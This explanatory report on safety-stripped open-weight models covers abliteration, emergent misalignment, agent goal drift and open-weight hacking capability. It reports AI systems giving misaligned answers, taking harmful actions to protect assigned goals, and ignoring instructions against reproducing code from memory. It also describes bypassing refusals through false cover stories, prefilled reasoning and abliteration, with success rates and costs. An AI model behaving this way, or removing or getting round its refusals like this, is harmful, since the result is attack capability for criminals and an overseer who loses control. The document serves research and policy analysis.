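Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops an abliteration tool, says abliteration "turns a model into an answering machine". He was quoted in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a November article on the spread of stripped models for the news site Transformer. Weidmann calls safety training "censorship" and has an interest in making the edit sound harmless, but his description fits Arditi and colleagues' finding that the edit removes most refusals and leaves the model otherwise much as it was.

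One commentator on Lermen and colleagues' Llama 3.1 experiment argued that abliteration is an alignment technique used by the wrong people. Alignment here means getting a model to behave as somebody intends. Meta intended its models to refuse harmful requests, but the refusals carried over only partly from chat to agent tasks. The person who abliterates a model intends it to obey, and the edited agents refused none of the tasks. On this view, a stripped agent is well aligned with whoever runs it. The commentator saw the result as limited good news, because it suggests that steering what a model does in chat also steers what it does with tools. The bad news is that people could use similar techniques to steer a model towards almost anything.

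The experiment supports this less strongly than it appears to. The unedited agents already completed most of the harmful tasks, so there were few refusals for the edit to remove. Every harmful task also included an instruction to do harm, which an obedient model and a hostile one would both have followed. Distinguishing between them requires a test in which nobody asks the model to do harm.

### What a stripped model still recognises

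The evidence mostly suggests that a model's sense of right and wrong doesn't depend on refusal alone, so removing refusal would not necessarily leave something close to a psychopath. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the internal signals behind refusal with those behind moral judgement in several open-weight models. In OLMo-3, whose developer publishes versions from throughout training, the signals for moral content had settled by the end of pre-training. The refusal signal was largely new after that point. Its similarity to the nearest equivalent in the base model was 0.155, where 1 means identical.

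Erasing that direction cut OLMo's refusals from 25% of requests to none and changed its accuracy on moral judgements by only two points. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while erasing random directions had almost no effect. An abliterated Llama may therefore be worse at telling right from wrong, but that is different from preferring harm.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals without removing a model's ability to recognize harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data, 84 of which became at least 10 percentage points more likely to comply with harmful requests. Simple classifiers built on the original models' internal activity could still pick out harmful requests when applied to the fine-tuned models. These models still seem to register that a request is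 harmful, but this no longer reliably leads to a refusal.

### Emergent misalignment

A model can get a destructive goal from an instruction, as ChaosGPT did. It can also get one from a villainous persona, which leaves the model to produce whatever suits the character, or from fine-tuning on harmful examples.

The best-known evidence on training comes from an experiment first published in February 2025 and later in Nature as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another model to score the answers for harm and discard incoherent ones.

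The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original gave none. These answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, and advice to a user who was tired of their husband to consider a hitman. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues use the term "emergent misalignment" for this effect, in which training on one narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly across many unrelated subjects.

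The effect also occurs in open-weight models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Betley and colleagues cite work that found the effect in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with as few as half a billion parameters.

Training a model on bad code can make it praise Nazis. A popular explanation is that bad code fits a malicious character better than a competent assistant, so the training shifts the model towards the malicious characters it absorbed in pre-training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes this account and cites the discovery of a "toxic persona" signal inside a model. The signal is active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and strengthening or weakening it changes how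 misaligned the model is. The paper proposes that the training also damages the model's general ability to play different characters.

In another experiment, Betley and colleagues transferred a persona from a prompt into a model's weights. They told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. It produced many with bad associations, such as 666. They then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the numbers alone. The resulting models gave misaligned answers, especially when the questions had the same format as the training examples. Fine-tuning on numbers generated without the evil instruction had almost no such effect.

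Calling these models hostile may still be an overstatement. *Position* (2026), which criticises how researchers study misalignment, reports fine-tuning models on two harmless datasets, one on aesthetic preferences and one scatological. On questions from the same test, 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers counted as misaligned, about as many as another group had found after training on malicious code. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence of malice, but this result can't explain away rates of 40% or 50%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. Betley and colleagues call the behaviour "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", and caution that their tests may not predict practical harm.

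### Does removing refusals have the same effect?

Betley and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments show that compliance with harmful requests and hostility can each occur without the other. One of their control models, fine-tuned to stop refusing, complied with harmful requests but did not show the broad misalignment of the models trained on insecure code. Those models typically still refused explicit harmful requests.

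A second control suggests why. The researchers used the same insecure code but had the user ask for the flaws, for example for teaching purposes. Neither this training nor training on secure code produced similar misalignment. Betley and colleagues infer that the intention implied by the examples matters more than their content. An assistant that hides flaws in the user's code is working against the user, but not if the user asked for them. The examples people use to remove refusals pair a harmful request with an answer to it, so they also show an assistant obeying the user.

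A stripped model may still be a riskier starting point for further training. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which emergent misalignment was stronger in "helpful-only" models, which have had no safety training, than in safety-trained ones. Someone who fine-tuned a stripped model on bad data for an unrelated purpose might end up with a more misaligned model than if they had started with the original.

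No one seems to have tested directly whether abliteration makes a model hostile. It uses no training examples from which the model could pick up a malicious character, so there is reason to expect less of this effect. But the edit can change more than refusals. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, abliterated models given the same evidence as the originals predicted rising Polish share prices more often, by 12 percentage points for Gemma and 7 for Qwen. They also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to criticise their own decisions. These changes aren't hostility, but they show that abliteration can alter a model's inclinations. The stripped agents that broke David and Gervais's workspace rules are more relevant, but they were working on security tasks, and a model can break a rule during such a task without seeking harm. Putting Betley and colleagues' eight questions to a few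 abliterated models would be an easy way to find out more.

### How long does a goal in the prompt last?

An agent can depart from its assigned goal as a run goes on, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment firm. They told an agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails from colleagues then pressed it towards the other goal, without ever ordering it to switch. The score for drift through actions compares two runs:

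goal drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − share under pressure

If an agent put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score would be 0.2. Negative results count as zero.

All four models drifted to some extent. When the prompt merely stated that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. They fell sharply when the prompt called profit the agent's "one and only goal" and included an instruction to ignore emissions. The most effective form of pressure was an appeal to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which are standard aims of post-training.

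In a harder version, the researchers told the agent to pursue the opposite goal temporarily and then return to its main one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead kept the incoming messages and replaced the agent's own responses with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense responses. Drift therefore seems to come more from the agent imitating its earlier actions than from the original instruction being far back in the context. The evidence is only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

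If imitation is the main cause, a hostile agent that keeps repeating one kind of action, such as sending threatening messages, should keep pursuing its goal fairly easily. An agent whose plan requires long intermediate work, such as earning money before it can attack anything, has more opportunity to get stuck doing that work.

Newer models hold to a goal better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the pressure test with eight models or variants, including the open-weight Qwen3-235B. Only GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably over 30 steps. The others were less steady when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the experiments.

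Menon and colleagues also let each agent pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote its prompt to demand lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. For such models, deleting a destructive instruction mid-run might not stop the agent, because its prompt still contains a history of pursuing the old goal. Restarting the agent with an empty history presumably would.

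None of these studies measured how long a persona lasts. A persona is also text in the prompt, so the same pressures probably affect it, and it is usually less specific. In Menon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini drifted under a vaguer prompt but not under a more explicit one, so an agent told only to be a villain may drift more than one given a definite target.

A trained tendency stays in a model's weights unless further training weakens it. Betley and colleagues cite work in which a small number of harmless examples notably reduced misalignment, and *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) shows an answer whose misalignment score fell from 95 to 55 after harmless training. An operator who wanted a malicious model would have no reason to train it this way. But the tendency is not dependable, since even GPT-4.1 gave ordinary answers about half the time.

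### Harm in pursuit of an ordinary goal

Agents can also do harm without a hostile goal, if harm is the only way to achieve an innocent one. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, November 2026) studies this in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with its safety training intact.

The researchers wrote twelve goals, from filing a weekly report on time to preventing a hundred deaths, and added two from earlier safety tests. They also chose six kinds of harm: leaking information, deception, impersonation, sabotage, coercion and withholding help. Each kind had three levels of severity. Withholding help, for example, ranged from a ten-minute delay to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. Pairing the 14 goals with the 18 harms gave 252 conflicts in which the model had to either do the harm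 or fail at the goal.

The researchers first had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms, which gave each a position on a scale of importance or severity. They then tested whether the two scales could predict the model's choices in the conflicts:

preference for harm = constant + a × importance of goal − b × severity of harm

Here *a* and *b* are fixed weights. This rule explained 56% of the variation in held-out conflicts, compared with 23% for goals alone and 30% for harms alone. The model's choices were roughly a trade-off, in which a more important goal outweighed a more severe harm. When the model had to pick one of two options, it nearly always chose harm in 135 of the 252 conflicts and nearly always declined in 62.

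For 94 of the conflicts, Jaipersaud and Creager also ran the model as an agent with a simulated mailbox.

| What the agent had in front of it | Runs ending in harmful action |
|---|---|
| The facts, and a statement that only the harmful action would save the goal | 45% |
| The facts alone | 25% |
| An unopened mailbox containing the facts | 3% |

Most of the apparent safety in the last figure came from the agent's failure to work out or resolve the situation. In 84% of all the runs with an unopened mailbox, it neither took the harmful action nor declined it, so only about 13% ended in an explicit refusal. A more capable model might not fail in this way. Removing refusals would not fix that failure, and could turn at most those 13% of runs into harmful ones. The study didn't test a stripped model, and its results cover only one model, released in 2024.

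### What a person could instil

A person can give an agent a specific destructive goal in a prompt, and a stripped model is unlikely to refuse it. Judging by the drift experiments, a recent model would probably keep to the goal for dozens of steps, particularly if the wording were explicit. Whether it would do so for days is unknown. Arike and colleagues tested runs of about 100,000 tokens and noted that agents were already doing tasks that take millions of tokens. Scaffolds can include the goal in the prompt every round, which should help, but the agent's own history can still lead it away from the goal.

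Training on harmful examples gives a person less control. It can make a model malicious in general, with some of that malice directed at its own user. The insecure-code models gave users dangerous advice and put flaws in code without saying so, while still refusing many openly harmful requests. Such a model would be a poor tool for an attacker. Training can install narrower behaviours more precisely. Betley and colleagues produced models that were misaligned only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and Reblitz-Richardson cites a 2024 study in which hidden behaviour of this kind survived safety training. A reaction to a trigger is still much simpler than a long-term aim, and none of these experiments trained a model to pursue a chosen destructive goal over many steps without instructions.

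The drift experiments also used ordinary models and mundane goals. A stripped model might hold to a destructive goal better if appeals to harmlessness work because of safety training. But it might also be easier to divert, because a model that obeys its operator may obey other people too. When Menon and colleagues put one goal in an agent's standing instructions and the opposite goal in a later message, several models usually followed the message.

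## How capable are the best open-weight models as agents?

As agents, the best open-weight models of late 2026 perform about as well as the best closed models did four to seven months earlier. With little human help, they can build working attacks on some real software and get partway through a simulated company network. They trail closed models by more on long tasks than on short ones, and by more on private tests than on public ones. Most of the evidence is about hacking, which testers have measured more closely than other dangerous skills.

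Much of that evidence comes from two of Z.ai's models, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) and GLM-5.3 (August 2026), but other open-weight models are also competitive. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on a general index in early December. Moonshot had filtered cyberattack material out of that model's training data.

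### How the lag is computed

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) computes the capability lag by giving open-weight and closed models the same tests. It then looks for an earlier closed model that did about as well as the open-weight one:

capability lag = release date of open-weight model − release date of comparable closed model

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applies this to two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest 18 need a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 would typically need more than ten years in the field. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

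The second kind of test is an attack on a simulated network. The main test has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

These results give the headline lag of four to seven months. AISI had previously estimated six to ten months, based on internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range seems to understate the lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking.

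AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't follow a long plan. The simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real, well-defended company would be harder to attack. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated their abilities.

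A lag in months compares release dates, but a company may have had a closed model for some time before releasing it. The lag also describes only the moment when the open-weight model comes out. Closed models keep improving after that, so the gap grows until a better open-weight model is released.

The lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability, because closed models improve at an uneven pace. In April 2026, two closed models appeared, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking skill since its testing began. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

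### GLM-5.2 against the closed models

The US testing centre CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. But CAISI found a large gap between GLM-5.2 and the strongest closed models available by July 2026. The table shows scores as percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
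| ExploitBench (building attacks on browser software) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

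ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. There are 16 possible milestones, ranging from reproducing a crash to running code of the attacker's choice. The score is the percentage of available milestones reached across all the flaws. GLM-5.2's score of 21.4 means that it reached about a fifth of the available milestones, not that it completed attacks on a fifth of the flaws. The early milestones it reached may be worth little to an attacker.

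To estimate the lag, CAISI combines several benchmarks with item response theory, a statistical method also used to score school exams. It estimates how difficult each task is and how able each model is, and puts the models on a common scale on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task:

odds for model A ÷ odds for model B = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points ahead solves it 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1). The method lets CAISI compare models that have not all taken the same tests, but a single score doesn't show which skills a model is better or worse at.

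CAISI ran the US models with their outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off, which is the right way to compare ability. But the public can use GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 only with those safeguards on. For someone choosing a model for a hostile agent, the practical difference is smaller than the difference in scores, because filters and account checks restrict access to part of the closed models' ability.

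### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

By the end of September, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had come close on some tests to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 is similarly good at building complete attacks and lacks meaningful safeguards.

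*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blogger's account of the study, gives the most detailed figures. It reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12.2%), compared with 56 of 410 (13.7%) for Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, chance would often produce a difference of this size, so the test gives no good reason to rank one model above the other.

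The second test had 100 tasks based on open-source programs. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program's execution 4% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 6% of the time. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Anthropic interprets this as the crossing of a threshold, which is reasonable, but the scores are too low to show much about how GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview compare.

An Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a copy of a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and built a working attack from them, which Anthropic reported to the browser's maintainer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working attack on Chrome from a known flaw. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a researcher's time, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

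These sessions show what the models can do when an expert chooses the target and occasionally steps in, but not how often they succeed. Flash's results on Zabihi and Pelaseyed's tasks also depended heavily on the set-up.

### Removing GLM-5.3's refusals

GLM-5.3 normally refuses an open request to attack a critical system. Anthropic tried three ways of getting around these refusals in a simulated environment, testing each one 50 times. A false cover story worked in 64% of the tests. Starting the model's reasoning for it, as though it had already decided to help, worked in 92%. After abliteration, the model complied in all 50.

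Even with no refusals in fifty tests, the true refusal rate could be up to about 6%. On a separate set of direct and clearly harmful requests, the abliterated model refused between 2% and 12% of the time, down from more than 90% for the original. Its performance on science questions did not fall. Vonk does not mention an equivalent check on hacking tasks, which would be more informative about a stripped hacking agent.

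The removal took about 2,200 hours of processor time, which would cost roughly $4,400. That is more than a thousand times what Volkov paid to strip Llama 3 70B in 2024, so model size seems to affect the cost. But Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need only about 600 hours, or $1,200, so much of the original cost seems to have come from working out how to do it. Other people also put modified versions online within days of the release.

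Fasano and colleagues add that the same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This comparison reflects differences in both safeguards and access. Claude refused when given the cover story, which is evidence of better safeguards. Claude's customers can't use the other two methods, because Anthropic's API doesn't let them write the model's reasoning and they don't have the weights. An abliterated Claude might comply just as often as the open-weight models.

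### A competitor's claims and other tests

Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, whose models are cheaper. Vonk points out that the study ends with a call for governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, which may reflect both real concern and commercial interest. The study doesn't mention that Z.ai had held back the weights for two weeks to finish its safety work.

Anthropic's main claim about ability holds up fairly well against other tests. In an assessment published twelve days earlier, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, but clearly weaker than the best US models, with a lag of about four months. This is consistent with Anthropic's result, since GLM-5.3 came out in August, four months after Mythos Preview, the closed model Anthropic compared it with. CAISI instead compared it with the best closed models available in September.

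GLM-5.3 also trailed the newer Claude Mythos 5 in Z.ai's own results. According to company figures reported by Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six on a timed test of building attacks, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. The extra four hours added only 25 tasks for GLM-5.3, compared with 66 for Mythos 5, which suggests that GLM-5.3 benefits less from additional time. The two were almost level at finding and confirming flaws, with GLM-5.3 scoring 84.5% and Mythos 5 scoring 83.8%.

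ExploitBench has now produced very different numbers for the same model, because each tester counted differently:

| Tester | What it counted | GLM-5.3 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete attacks, as a share of all attempts | 12.2% | 13.7% (Mythos Preview) |
| Z.ai | The company's reported overall score | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| CAISI | Best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) |

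The scores are mainly useful for comparing models within a row. CAISI may have changed its scoring after it tested GLM-5.2 in July, so GLM-5.3's 61.1% may not be comparable with GLM-5.2's score, which was just over a third as high. CAISI found a wider gap on ExploitGym, another benchmark for building attacks, where GLM-5.3 scored 9.4% and the best US model scored 44.4%.

Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code and rated it at more than twice the previous model's, according to the 日本時事新聞 news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

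Irregular, an AI security company, tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out attacks with many dependent stages, which is closer to what a hostile agent would have to do. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once. In those scenarios, it moved through simulated networks, coordinated work on several machines and repaired its own tools when they failed. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun to show similar progress with GPT-5.2, eight months before GLM-5.3.

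Irregular used the official version of the model, with its safety training intact, and the model refused none of the tasks. An attacker would have gained nothing on these tasks by stripping that training. A lack of skill better explains the ten scenarios the model never completed.

Another of Irregular's tests casts some doubt on what high scores mean. GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had inserted into open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed, the model had reconstructed some of the original code from memory, which contributed to its answer. Remembering the original can help a model notice what the testers changed, but it would help much less with a flaw that was already in the published code, and not at all with a company's private software. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so this is a problem for these tests in general.

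GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory in testing, even though its instructions explicitly forbade it. An agent that does this may also disobey an operator, including an attacker, who tells it to stay quiet or leave certain machines alone.

At least one test used current software instead of a prepared exercise. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an October report on Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Users cannot protect themselves by updating during that interval because the update is not yet available.

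### Ability outside hacking

A hostile agent would need more than hacking skill. It might have to write and maintain software, do research or manage a long project. There is less evidence about how well models do these things, and AISI warns that its results can't be used to judge other abilities.

CAISI's July scores suggest that open-weight models are nearly as good as closed ones at answering questions but considerably weaker at extended work. On graduate-level science questions, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and the closed Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. The gap may be small partly because the test is too easy to separate models that score this close to the maximum. On PortBench, which requires rebuilding a whole program in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as Mythos Preview.

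The two software tests in the table also differ in whether they are public. SWE-Bench Verified is, so its problems and solutions may be in models' training data. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test. GLM-5.2's score was 93% of GPT-5.5's on SWE-Bench Verified but only 53% on PortBench. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

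PortBench is a single test of a different kind of task, but a broader comparison found a similar pattern. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks of various abilities and found a lag of roughly four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. This suggests that estimates based on public tests understate the lag. It doesn't prove that open-weight developers train on public tests more than closed developers do, since both can.

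Epoch AI, which combines many tests into an index of general ability, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. The gap in scores was about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI estimated a longer lag, about seven months, on a test of visual and spatial reasoning in which models answered questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score on that test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

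The main biology finding among these evaluations comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The biology tasks test knowledge and planning, so success at them doesn't show that an agent could do laboratory work.

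### Task length and time horizons

The evaluation group METR measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, called its time horizon. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

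A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to finish all 32 steps in AISI's simulated network, and GLM-5.2 stalled well before the end. This is consistent with a time horizon below 20 hours for this kind of work, but one network is not enough to estimate the horizon. The steps also differ in length, so a model that completes a third of them has not necessarily done a third of the work.

If time horizons grow exponentially, a lag in months can be converted into a difference in task length:

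open-weight horizon = closed horizon × 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the best closed models can do 16-hour tasks, and this figure doubles every four months. An open-weight model four months behind could do eight-hour tasks, and one eight months behind could do four-hour tasks. If the doubling time fell to two months, a model four months behind the best closed models could do only four-hour tasks when they could do 16-hour ones. These numbers are invented, but they show how open-weight models could fall further behind in ability while the lag in months stayed the same.

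A steady lag gives defenders little reassurance, because the open-weight horizon doubles as fast as the closed one. Whatever length of task a destructive plan requires, open-weight models will reach it a few months after closed models do, if the lag holds and developers keep publishing weights.

### Is the lag shrinking?

The gap between open-weight and closed models has clearly shrunk over several years. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, compared models on four tests and set the best score of each period to 100. Llama 2 70B scored 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Open-weight models closed that gap only when Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, more than a year after GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 came within two points of GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier.

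The trend since then is less clear. AISI found that the lag in hacking narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. But Epoch AI estimated the lag in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, so it did not narrow and may have grown slightly. *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek-R1.

Even estimates for the same model differ. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind in hacking, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it six to seven months behind in October, using Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. The two estimates are based on different tests, combined in different ways, so a difference of two or three months between them is not good evidence that the lag has changed. The narrowing AISI found is only about that large, but it is more convincing than most because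 AISI did both sets of tests.

GLM-5.3 reached Mythos Preview's level on Anthropic's two tests within about four months, which also shows that the April jump in closed models' ability did not open a lasting gap. KrASIA, a business news site, describes this as progress in a narrower set of abilities, not a sign that Z.ai has caught up in all areas.

### The hardware needed

Downloading a model is free, but the largest ones need expensive machines. A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the processors that run it, so the basic requirement is easy to estimate:

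memory for weights = number of weights × bytes per weight

Developers often store each weight in two bytes. Storing it less precisely, in one byte or about half a byte, saves memory but may slightly reduce accuracy. OpenAI's larger open-weight model uses just over half a byte per weight. CAISI ran a one-byte version of GLM-5.2 and reproduced Z.ai's published results on two tests, so the compression did not significantly lower the model's scores on those tests.

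Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes and require 20 H200s, a common data-centre processor with 141 gigabytes of memory. Stored at half a byte each, they would fit on 10. The text of the task takes up additional memory, and an agent's history can be very long.

Published figures for GLM-5.3's size conflict. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion weights. Even at one byte each, these would not fit on any single processor of the kinds CAISI used for GLM-5.2. Vonk notes that the weights fill 141 files and need data-centre hardware.

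Few individuals own such machines, but many could rent them. Anthropic's figures for removing GLM-5.3's refusals imply a price of about $2 per processor-hour. At that rate, eight processors would cost $16 an hour, or nearly $400 a day. A criminal group could afford this, as could many individuals, at least for a few days. Running hundreds of agents for months would cost much more, although several agents can share one copy of the weights.

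Paying a company that already hosts the model is often cheaper than paying for processors to run it. AISI estimated that one run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' own prices. The same run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But a hosting company can keep logs and close accounts, and customers can run a stripped version only if the company offers one or accepts uploaded weights. An attacker who wants both privacy and full control therefore has to pay for processors.

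Smaller models avoid most of these costs but are less capable. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. If that gap still holds, a stripped model on a home computer in late 2026 has roughly the general ability of the leading models of late 2025. It may do worse on long tasks, because a consumer card has little memory left for the agent's history after loading the model.

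## How are safety-stripped models used in practice?

Thousands of safety-stripped models are free to download, and people use them for security testing, research, fiction and crime, in unknown proportions. Hackers have run real attacks with open-weight models, but it is rarely clear whether they had stripped the models' safety training or needed to. Nobody seems to have publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3. The absence of such reports is fairly good evidence that the model has not caused a catastrophe, but much weaker evidence that criminals aren't using it.

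### The supply

Many stripped models are on Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing model files. In 2024, Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale counted 771 models there labeled "abliterated". By July 2026, the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or something similar, according to Stokel-Walker. The later count includes more labels, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the growth. The same stripped model can also appear several times, in different sizes and file formats.

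Stripped models are still a tiny share of the models on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all of the site's roughly 3.27 million public model repositories in November. The tagged models make up about 0.2% of that total, though their share of downloads could be quite different.

Some uploaders state what their models are for, which a tag like "uncensored" doesn't reveal. Stokel-Walker found versions of DeepSeek and GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive hacking. The makers of one GLM-5.3 version claim they tested it by generating working ransomware and programs that record keystrokes. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, and in early October it removed a GLM-5.3 version marketed for attacks. Other stripped models from the same uploader stayed up, including a version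 of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. The company did not explain why it removed one and left the others.

People who download stripped models also take a risk, because the files come from a stranger instead of the original developer. Düzgün's scan found five models with malicious content, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. The main campaign hid a program for controlling Windows computers remotely, and another targeted coding agents. Düzgün counts the downloads as victims, but someone can download a file without running it. The scan covered models of every kind, so it doesn't show that stripped ones are especially dangerous to their users.

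### Paid services

Criminals can also pay for a chatbot that someone else set up to answer anything. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, they buy purpose-built malicious models, jailbreak prompts and stolen API keys from one another. The keys let a program use a hosted model at someone else's expense.

Chatbots sold to criminals as purpose-built can be existing general-purpose models. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two such chatbots sold under the same brand name. One ran on Grok, a hosted model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The sellers seem to have relied at least partly on special instructions in the prompt to jailbreak the models.

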